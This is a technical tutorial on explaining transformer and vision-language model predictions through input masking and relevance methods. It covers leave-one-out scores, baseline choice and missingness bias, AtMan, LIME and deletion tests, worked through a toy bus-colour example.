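# Explaining the Predictions of Transformers and Image-Text Models by Masking Inputs and Propagating Relevance

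## What an attribution map is and what it is computed from

An attribution map gives each part of a model's input a score for how much that part contributed to one prediction. In a photograph, the parts are usually small squares, and drawing the scores over the picture gives a heatmap that is bright where the scores are high. In a sentence, the parts are words or pieces of words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the map of a text as a list of real numbers a₁, …, aₙ, one for each piece of the input. Relevance is the score that a method gives to an input or to a value inside the model.

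People want attribution maps because a model can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. A model that labels a photograph "bus" may have relied on the bus or on the bus lane under it, and the label alone is not enough to tell which.

Every map explains one number, the target output. This may be the probability of a class, its logit (the raw score that a final step converts to a probability), or the log-probability of a whole written answer. Maps of the same photograph for different targets, such as "bus" and "tree", should differ. A method that produces the same heatmap for both is probably showing what stands out in the picture rather than what drove either prediction.

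### From pixels and words to tokens

The models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of the input, each turned into a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length. For text, a tokeniser splits the sentence into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, about 37,000 entries in the original English–German system, and the model looks up a learned vector for each. Attention alone ignores the order of the tokens, so the model adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position.

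*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a word. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches becomes 196 tokens. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which one learned matrix converts into the token's vector. The model then adds position vectors, as with text.

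The Vision Transformer also puts one extra token, the classification token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts as a learned vector that doesn't come from any patch, and the classifier at the end of the network takes only the token's final state as input. All the information the classifier receives about the image therefore reaches the classification token from the patches through attention.

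### How attention mixes the tokens

In each layer of the network, three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sequence, which gives one matching score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the keys, and applies the softmax function: exponentiate each score, then divide by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The token's new content is the average of all the values under these weights. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

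A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

O = AV

Row i of the attention matrix A holds the weights used to combine the values of all tokens, including token i, into the output for token i. Suppose a sequence has two tokens and the scaled scores for one of them are 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output for that token is 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push softmax into a region where it barely responds to changes in the scores and learning stalls.

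A layer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own matrices. They are the heads. The original transformer had eight per layer, with d = 64, and it joined their outputs and passed them through one more matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Two further parts hold the stack together. A residual connection adds the output of each step to its input instead of replacing it, and layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. In the Vision Transformer, a layer that receives the tokens z computes

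z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z

and then

z″ = feedforward(norm(z′)) + z′

Attribution becomes difficult after the first layer, because a token that began as the top left patch then also contains information from every other patch. By the last layer, the vector in that position may not represent the top left corner at all. The smallest Vision Transformer has 12 layers of 12 heads. For a 224 × 224 image, it produces 144 attention matrices of 197 rows and 197 columns, or about 5.6 million weights per prediction. An attribution map has to reduce these weights, along with everything the feed-forward networks did, to 196 numbers. A common shortcut is to display one row of one attention matrix as the heatmap, though researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a prediction.

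### Four ways of joining images and text

Models that take both images and text differ in where they combine the two. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) puts words and image regions into one sequence, where ordinary self-attention (attention among the tokens of a single sequence) mixes them from the first layer on. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) first runs words and image regions through separate encoders, then connects them by co-attention in both directions, with queries from one side and keys and values from the other. CLIP, presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), uses one encoder to reduce the image to a single vector and another to do the same for the caption. Its output is the cosine similarity of the two vectors times a learned scale factor, so image and text tokens never mix. A fourth design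 passes the output of a vision encoder through a connecting module, the projector, into a language model, which writes its answer token by token. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) built the assistant LLaVA this way with a single matrix as the projector, and *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same three parts as the typical vision-language model.

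The target output changes with the design. On questions about images, VisualBERT chooses among 3,129 frequent answers, so one explains the score of the chosen answer. For CLIP the natural target is the similarity between this image and this caption. In the generative kind, the probability of an answer is a product with one factor per token, each factor conditional on the image, the question and the answer so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

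log p(answer) = Σ log p(token i | image, question, earlier answer tokens)

A map can explain the whole sum or a single term, such as the term for the word "red" in "The bus is red". The two maps can be very different, because once "The bus is" is given, much of the rest of the sentence follows from grammar.

Models also differ in what they use as image tokens. In VisualBERT and LXMERT, an object detector proposes boxes around likely objects, 36 per image in LXMERT, and each box becomes a token, instead of each square patch. A map over these tokens therefore ranks boxes and cannot score anything the detector missed. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, notes that such region tokens suit questions about particular objects but may lose the overall scene.

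Recent generative models split an image into patches and then merge them to save computation. Models in the Qwen3.5 line merge blocks of s × s neighbouring patches, which divides the token count by s², according to the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 cuts an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and averages these down to 256 visual tokens. Each Gemma token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide, and a map that scores the language model's visual tokens cannot be sharper than that. The map may also be less local than it looks, because the vision encoder's attention mixes information across patches before the language model receives them.

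### Two families of methods

Perturbation methods remove or alter inputs, run the model again and record how the target output changes. They work even when the model's internals are inaccessible, provided it returns a probability or some other score. However, they require choosing a baseline, which is what replaces a removed input, such as grey pixels or a mask token. They also require many runs. Removing Gemma's 256 visual tokens one at a time takes 257 runs, including one with nothing removed. Propagation methods run the model once, keep its internal values, and pass relevance back from the output through the layers by fixed rules until it reaches the tokens. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) defines the relevance of an input as the amount of the output attributable to it, and the relevances together should add up to the output or to something proportional to it. Propagation takes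 about as much computation as one backward pass, which training performs at every step. It requires full access to the weights and a separate rule for every kind of operation in the network, and different rules give different maps.

Achtibat and colleagues, who advocate a propagation method, call perturbation economically infeasible for large models. Their objection is strongest for scoring values inside the network, where perturbation has to be repeated for each layer. For twenty image regions and one short answer, a few hundred extra runs are practical. Some authors use more categories than perturbation and propagation. Sun, for example, lists gradient methods, local surrogate models, Shapley methods and attention weights alongside plain perturbation. But surrogate and Shapley methods also alter inputs, and gradients travel backwards through the layers as relevance does, so the two categories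 cover most of these methods.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. A heatmap that highlights the bus when the model answers "bus" is plausible. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

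An explanation that helps people work better is not necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Sun uses a separate term, utility, for helping users reach their goals. Asking people to rate faithfulness by eye also fails, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the map.

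Heatmaps raise a further difficulty because they give each input one score, which makes most sense if the inputs contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg identify independence as an assumption behind the use of heatmaps, without endorsing it. They also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than look for counterexamples.

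### The deletion and insertion tests

The usual way to measure a map's faithfulness without human judges is to test whether removing the inputs it scores highest lowers the model's performance most. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek et al., 2015) replaced small regions of an image with random values, starting with the highest-scoring, until 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, had been replaced. *RISE* (Petsiuk et al., 2018) proposed the pair of tests that later papers adopted.

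The deletion test removes pixels or tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and records the target output after each step. The result is the area under the curve (AUC) of the output plotted against the fraction removed. A lower AUC is better because it means the output falls early. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.9 for an image of four patches. If removing the patches in the order of one map gives 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area, with straight lines between the points, is ¼ × (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.325. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the area is 0.675, so the first map scores better. The drop can be steep in practice. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an image from the RISE experiments in which covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the classification.

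The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the inputs, highest score first. The output should rise early, so a larger area under the output curve is better.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use two related tests. Their positive perturbation test is deletion, with the highest-scoring tokens removed first. Their negative perturbation test removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, so a large area under the curve is good. Deleting the lowest-scoring tokens until k remain leaves the same input as inserting the top k, so negative perturbation and insertion give the same area if they use the same baseline and recorded output. They record accuracy over 10,000 questions instead of one probability. They remove tokens from either the image or the text, and accuracy never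 falls to zero because the model can still guess from the other input.

Areas can be compared only between maps for the same model, images and baseline. It is also unclear how far the tests can be trusted, because an image with many regions greyed out resembles few of the model's training images.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Real models have no known correct attributions to check against, so it helps to have a toy model whose behaviour is completely known. This model answers a question about the colour of a bus in a picture. Its three inputs are patch A and patch B, which both show red paint, and the word "colour" from the question. The target output is the probability of the answer "red", which is 0.9 if the word and at least one patch are present, and 0.1 otherwise.

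| Patch A | Patch B | Word "colour" | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | absent | 0.1 |
| present | absent | absent | 0.1 |
| absent | present | absent | 0.1 |
| absent | absent | present | 0.1 |
| present | present | absent | 0.1 |
| present | absent | present | 0.9 |
| absent | present | present | 0.9 |
| present | present | present | 0.9 |

The inputs do not contribute independently. Either patch can replace the other, and neither the paint nor the word has any effect alone. Both patterns are common in real images. For example, a bus that fills a quarter of the frame covers about 64 of Gemma's 256 visual tokens. Many of those tokens show the same red, and none of them affects the answer unless the question asks about colour.

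## Removing one patch or word and measuring the change in probability

The simplest perturbation method removes one input, runs the model again and takes the difference. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the leave-one-out score of input i as

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

where x is the full input and f(x) the target output. A positive score means that the output fell when the input went missing, so the input supported the prediction. A negative score means that the input counted against it. The method takes one run per input plus one with everything present. The runs don't depend on each other, so a computer can do many at once, but You and colleagues still call the cost prohibitive for modern models. An advantage of the score is that it depends only on the model's outputs. Two networks that compute the same function in different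 ways always get the same leave-one-out scores, which is not true of every propagation method.

### Probability, logit or log-probability

The scores depend heavily on the choice of target output, especially when the model is nearly certain. Suppose a model answers "Is there a bus?" with a single logit for "yes", log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". The logit is 6 for the whole picture. Removing only the road lowers it to 3, removing only the wheels lowers it to 0, and removing only the windows lowers it to −3.

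| Region removed | Probability of "yes" | Fall in logit | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.998 | | | |
| road | 0.953 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| wheels | 0.500 | 6 | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| windows | 0.047 | 9 | 0.950 | 3.046 |

Removing the windows lowers the logit three times as much as removing the road does. It lowers the probability 21 times as much and the log-probability 66 times as much. A heatmap of the changes in probability would show the road as almost black, because a probability close to 1 hardly changes until the evidence is much weaker.

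The order of the regions is the same in all three columns, but this is only guaranteed when there are two possible answers. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose the logits are 8 for "bus" and 7 for "lorry", and no other class comes close, so "bus" has a probability of 0.73. Removing one patch lowers both logits by 2, which gives a score of 2 in logits and 0 in probability. Removing another patch instead leaves "bus" at 8 and raises "lorry" to 9, which gives a score of 0 in logits and 0.46 in probability. The scores differ because the logit measures support for "bus" alone, while its probability also depends on the logits of the other classes.

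Recording only the model's final answer loses the most information. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven vision-language models whether an object was in a photograph, then blacked out the object. Most of the answers stayed at "yes", but the margin log p(yes) − log p(no) fell. For written answers, *VAttnPO* (2026) measures the effect of its interventions by the drop in log-probability of the model's original answer. Log-probability has no lower limit, so a tiny change in probability can produce a large drop. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers log-probability by 2.3, slightly more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.1, though only the fall from 0.9 would usually change the answer.

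### Inputs that replace or require each other

In the toy model of the bus, the probability of "red" is 0.9 when all three inputs are present. The leave-one-out scores are

patch A: 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

patch B: 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

the word "colour": 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

This map implies that the model answered a question about the colour of a bus without using the picture. Each zero is correct in that removing that patch alone changes nothing. But removing both patches lowers the probability to 0.1, because either patch is enough on its own. Adding up the scores doesn't reveal the problem, because their sum, 0.8, is exactly the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none.

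The opposite error occurs when inputs have an effect only in combination, because the scores then sum to more than the total change. If patch B is absent from the start, patch A and the word each score 0.8, so the scores sum to 1.6 even though the total change is 0.8. You et al. give a simpler example, the function x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and setting any input to zero brings it to 0, so each input scores 24 and the scores sum to 72.

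Leave-one-out therefore gives redundant inputs too little credit and jointly needed inputs too much. Adding a single patch or word to an empty input produces the opposite errors. Two jointly needed inputs each score zero because neither works alone, and two interchangeable inputs each get full credit.

Sometimes either of two whole inputs, such as an image and a text, is also enough on its own, and sometimes both are necessary. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (*I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, two inputs together and then each one alone. One task presented the same mathematical function as text and as a picture and asked about its parity. In 80.9% of cases, each input alone produced the same answer as both together, so a leave-one-out score based on the answer would be zero for both. In another task, the models named a film's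 genres from its plot summary and poster. In 38% of these cases, neither input alone produced the same answer as both together, although this figure counts a single added or missing genre as a different answer.

Image tokens are also highly redundant. Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of them at random, and the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3% on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image. The models did use the images, since their accuracy without any image was close to chance. Deleting a single token should therefore usually change almost nothing, and a leave-one-out map of single tokens may be mostly noise.

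Removing groups of patches helps if a group contains all the copies of the evidence. But someone has to choose the groups, and there are too many to try them all. An image of 256 tokens has 32,640 pairs, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional token.

### What it means for an input to be absent

The formula requires running the model without input i. A photograph has no empty pixels, so a method that removes a region has to fill it with something else. *REVEX* (2024) lists the usual choices. RISE fills regions with black, the occlusion-sensitivity method uses grey, and LIME, which fits a simple model to many masked copies of the input, uses the region's mean colour.

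None of these fills is neutral. A black square on a white wall looks like a new object with hard edges, while on a night sky it changes very little. Filling a region with its own mean colour fails badly for the question about the bus, because the mean colour of a red patch is red. The mean colour of the whole dataset avoids this but leaves another visible square. Blurring adds no hard edges but also keeps the red. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that they could still roughly recognise the class of pictures they had blurred entirely. But *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blurred, all-zero and random-noise baselines and got the best results from blurring, which kept the pictures closest to natural ones. Choosing a fill therefore involves a trade-off between removing the information completely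 and keeping the image similar to those the model was trained on.

A generative model can fill the removed patch with plausible background, but the new content also affects the prediction. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that such fills changed the captions vision-language models wrote and shifted their attention in the filled regions.

The outline of a masked area can also reveal what was removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can carry information about the class, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates the problem with a mask in the shape of sunglasses. A rectangle hides the outline, but it may also cover neighbouring objects, as *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025)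 points out. InternVL3-8B, one of seven models that Lan and colleagues tested on POPE, confirmed the presence of an object in 97% of intact pictures, in 80% after they blacked out the object along its outline, and in 57% after they blacked out its whole bounding box. The box hides both the outline and some of the surroundings, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the further drop.

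Removing words raises similar problems. A mask token suits models trained with one, such as VisualBERT, but most generative language models have none. Padding tokens normally fill the end of a short sequence, so they are unusual in the middle of a sentence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) nevertheless replaces removed words with padding tokens and blurs removed image regions. Deleting a word avoids inserting an unusual token, but it shifts every later word one position earlier and may change the meaning of the sentence. For example, deleting "not" from "Which bus is not red?" leaves a fluent question with the opposite meaning, so the change in the output measures the effect of asking a different question.

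### Dropping tokens and masking attention

Transformers allow a cleaner removal because attention works on a sequence of any length. Jain and colleagues left out the tokens of the removed region instead of filling it with a colour. They did this after adding the position vectors, so the model still had the correct location of every visible patch.

Attention masking has the same effect in a plain Vision Transformer. It sets the matching score of a blocked token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives the token a weight of zero. The other weights grow so that the total remains one, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. The paper also notes that the result shows how much closing a route hurts the model's performance, but not whether the model normally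 uses that route.

In a model that writes answers about images, it also matters where the removal takes place. *HSCR* (2025) uses four places: the pixels, the patches before they enter the vision encoder, the attention inside the encoder, and the visual tokens after the projector. Deleting visual tokens after the projector is easy to implement, but Lan and colleagues warn that it may not fully remove the content of their regions, because the encoder has already mixed the patches. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) dropped the visual tokens of an object and found that models still reported the object at a high rate. The paper explains this by the models' reliance on the surroundings, such as a street around a missing fire hydrant, but object content left in the remaining tokens may also contribute.

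Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measured how close each kind of removal comes to having no image. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B 100 questions from POPE, removed all the image tokens in one of six ways, and compared the answer probabilities with those from a text-only run. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the probability of an answer in the text-only run and q is its probability after the removal. The divergence is zero when the two runs give the same probabilities.

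| What happens to the image tokens | Divergence from the text-only run |
|---|---|
| attention masking | 0.37 |
| mean embedding of the dataset | 1.38 |
| padding-token embedding | 1.45 |
| tokens of a black image | 2.72 |
| tokens of a blurred image | 3.14 |
| tokens of a grey image | 3.27 |

Attention masking comes closest by a wide margin. However, the high values for black and grey may not be mistakes by the model, because a grey rectangle is still a picture, and "no" is the right answer to whether it shows a dog. Scores from a grey baseline compare the photograph with a blank picture, while attention masking compares it with something close to no picture. Readers of the map need to know which comparison was used.

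### The ResNet that answered "crossword puzzle"

A more serious problem than leaked information is that the fill itself can push the model towards a particular answer, an effect that Jain and colleagues named missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer with 22 million. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels step by step, either in random order or by how much each patch stood out. For the ResNet they painted the patches black, since a convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels. For the transformer they dropped the removed patches' tokens.

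When half of each image was removed, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm with randomly placed black squares as a crossword puzzle, which the squares resemble. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least conspicuous patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones. The transformer mostly kept its predictions, and when it changed them, it tended to choose a related class.

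The comparison changes both the network and the kind of removal. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the transformer too. It was more biased than when tokens were dropped, but still much less biased than the ResNet, so much of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture. For the ResNet, filling patches with mean or random colours gave similar results to black, while blurring reduced the bias without removing it.

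They then examined how the bias affects explanations, using LIME with eight fill colours, each with red, green and blue set to either minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between the two sets of top-ranked patches. For the ResNet, the overlap was hardly greater than between random rankings, so the explanation depended mostly on a fill colour that had nothing to do with the photograph. When tokens were dropped instead, the explanations agreed perfectly, but only because no fill colour was used, so their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

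Top-k ablation gives better evidence. This form of the deletion test removes the k patches an explanation ranks highest and records whether the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues tested each network with four sets of explanations: its own, those of a copy of the same architecture with a different random seed, those of the other architecture, and random ones. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish real explanations from random ones. On the transformer, its own explanations changed the predictions most often, followed by its copy's, and random ones had little effect. Training the ResNet on images with half of the patches missing made the test informative. But the retrained network is a different model, so explanations of its predictions may not apply to the original.

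### Masking in current models

The finding seems to hold in part for current vision-language models. The recent studies cited here test parts of the problem, but none repeats the comparison of explanations across eight colours.

Transformers also have this bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a Vision Transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking, again with a KL divergence. If a model labels half of the scans healthy before masking and 80% afterwards, the bias is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. This measure can overstate the bias, because some shift towards "healthy" is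 justified if the masks hide tumours.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model itself. They replace the logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions on complete ones. This requires only six numbers for two classes, yet it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. However, the fit also favors outputs that stay the same when important evidence is removed. They tested the method on medical images, medical text and tables, but not on any model that takes images and text together.

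Black areas harm vision-language models less than they harmed the ResNet. When Lan and colleagues blacked out 75% of each picture, the seven models still answered between 76% and 81% of the POPE questions correctly, compared with 94% to 98% for intact pictures. However, these are yes/no questions, so the models could not give an answer like "crossword puzzle". Similar errors do appear when models describe pictures freely. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) reports that after masking or blurring, a model described dogs or cows in a scene with chickens. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) also found that some models kept referring to content that the mask had covered.

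Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the choice of baseline still changes the scores. For each of their 100 questions, they calculated how strongly the text rather than the image drove the answer. The average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the removal method, but the ranking of the questions barely changed, and every method's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.947 with the ranking from attention masking. This agreement is much stronger than the near-random agreement of the ResNet's explanations. But the ranking of whole questions could remain stable even if the ranking of patches within each image changed considerably.

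### AtMan: weakening a token inside the attention computation

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, neither paint over a token nor delete it. They reduce the attention it receives. The method came out of the company Aleph Alpha, and Aleph Alpha's *Explainability*, a guide to its products, presents AtMan under its explainability method. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the complete input and record the loss of the target, which is −log p(target). For a target of several tokens, take the average.
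2. Choose a token i. In every layer and every head, multiply column i of the matching scores QKᵀ/√d by 1 − f before the softmax. Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9, so the scores shrink to a tenth.
3. Run the model again with these changes and record the new loss.
4. Subtract the old loss from the new one. The difference is the relevance of token i. Undo the changes and repeat for the next token.

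The result is a leave-one-out score in log-probability, except that the patch or word is weakened instead of removed. In one example, the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The loss is initially 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18. "Burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2.

Moving a matching score toward zero can leave the attention weight high or even raise it. In the earlier example, the two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 and weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppressing the first lowers its score to 0.2 but its weight only to 0.55. If its score were −2, suppression would raise the score to −0.2 and the weight from 0.12 to 0.45. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that a token with a score of zero still receives attention. They tried adding log f to the score instead, which always lowers the weight when f is below 1. This worked slightly better for single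 tokens but slightly worse in combination with the second part of the method.

That second part deals with redundancy. Deiseroth and colleagues observe that suppressing a single token often fails when the same information occurs several times, as it does in most images. AtMan calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of token embeddings once, before the first layer. When it suppresses token i, it also suppresses every token k whose similarity sᵢₖ is at least 0.7, multiplying that token's scores by 1 − f·sᵢₖ. With f = 0.9, a token with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28% of its score.

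In the bus example, the two red patches would probably be similar enough for AtMan to suppress them together. If suppression worked as well as removal, each patch would score log 0.9 − log 0.1 = 2.2, the same as the word. Neither patch would score zero any more, but each would get credit for the effect of suppressing both. Similarity is also an imperfect sign that patches are redundant. A red awning that has no effect on the prediction could score highly because suppressing it also suppresses the bus, and two patches that look nothing alike, such as a wheel and a destination sign, could still replace each other as evidence for "bus".

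AtMan runs the model once per token. It needs no backward pass, so it uses about as much memory as running the model normally. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took between one and three seconds of total computing time. This was roughly ten times as long as the propagation method of Chefer and colleagues took, but that method used more than twice as much memory as AtMan.

On 27,871 images, AtMan reached a mean average precision of 65.5, compared with 58.3 for Chefer's method. Precision is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the outline people drew around the object. It measures plausibility, so a faithful map would score lower if the model recognised a bus by the bus lane. The finding that full masking did worse than gentle suppression has the same limitation, because Deiseroth and colleagues chose their settings by agreement with those outlines.

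## LIME: fitting a simple model to masked copies of the input

Leave-one-out gives both red patches in the bus example a score of zero because it never removes them together. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead removes random groups of inputs and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier that returns a probability. The simple model, called the surrogate model, is usually a weighted sum of the inputs that are present. It only has to approximate the real model's outputs on masked copies of one photograph or text, and its weights are the attribution map.

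### The algorithm

To explain the output f(x) for an input x, LIME takes these steps:

1. Divide the input into d parts. The parts of a text are its distinct words. The parts of a photograph are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, such as a window or a piece of sky.
2. Draw a random vector z′ of d zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it.
3. Build the masked input z by greying out the removed superpixels or deleting the removed words. Run the model on it and record f(z).
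4. Give the sample the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance between the original and the masked copy, and σ is the kernel width. Copies with few parts missing count most.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N samples.
6. Select K parts with Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. Relaxing the penalty lets parts in until there are K.
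7. Fit the weights of these K parts by weighted least squares, without the penalty, and display them.

All of this minimises one objective over a class G of simple models g:

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss L is the surrogate's squared error over the samples, with samples closer to the original input counting more. The term Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and to infinity otherwise, because people can't take in hundreds of weights. Finding the best K parts exactly would be intractable, so they use Lasso to approximate them.

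*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes some details in which the released software differs from the LIME paper. For images, the software draws 1,000 samples and keeps each superpixel with probability ½. It fills removed superpixels with their own mean colour and fits the weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that slightly shrinks large weights. For text, it draws 5,000 samples and removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so no copies of that word remain in the sample.

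### The bus example

The toy model has three parts and therefore only eight possible masked copies. If all eight count equally, the least-squares fit is

g = −0.1 + 0.2A + 0.2B + 0.6(word)

where each symbol is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Parts present | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| word | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
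| A and word | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B and word | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A, B and word | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each patch now scores 0.2 instead of the zero it got from leave-one-out, so the map no longer implies that the picture had no effect on the output. Patch A affects the output only when the word is present and patch B is missing, which is true of a quarter of the combinations of the other two parts. It then raises the output by 0.8, so its score is a quarter of 0.8. The word raises the output by 0.8 whenever at least one patch is present, so it scores three quarters of 0.8, or 0.6.

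The surrogate matches the model exactly on the full input, but on the empty input it gives −0.1, which is not a possible probability. Its error is largest for the word alone, because a weighted sum cannot capture how the word's effect depends on a patch being present. Its R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces, is 0.73.

LIME's advantage over leave-one-out also shrinks quickly as more patches show the same thing. If ten patches showed the same red paint, each would score 0.0008, because a random half of the picture almost always includes one of the other nine. Superpixels help because they tend to merge neighbouring areas of the same colour, so masking one removes much of the red paint at once.

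### What the weights converge to

With a very wide kernel and many samples, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight of superpixel j approaches

2 × (average output when j is present − average output over all samples)

For the word in the bus example, this is 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6. They also prove that the weights settle around a fixed limit for any kernel width, but the number of samples needed to guarantee this grows with d⁷e^(4/ν²), where ν is the software's kernel width. At the default of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. This bound is far higher than necessary, since 1,000 samples were enough to match the theory on images of handwritten digits.

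Garreau and Mardaoui test the formula on a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If it extends over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). They consider this even division sensible, but the total weight also shrinks as p grows, so cutting an object into more pieces can make it look less important. The total is about 1 for two superpixels and 0.31 for five, although the detector's output still falls from 1 to 0 when any of them is missing.

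LIME is also linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For a model that is itself a weighted sum of pixel values, a superpixel's weight is

Σ λ × (pixel value − replacement value)

over its pixels, where λ is the model's coefficient for each pixel. A region that already has the colour of its replacement scores zero, however large its coefficients.

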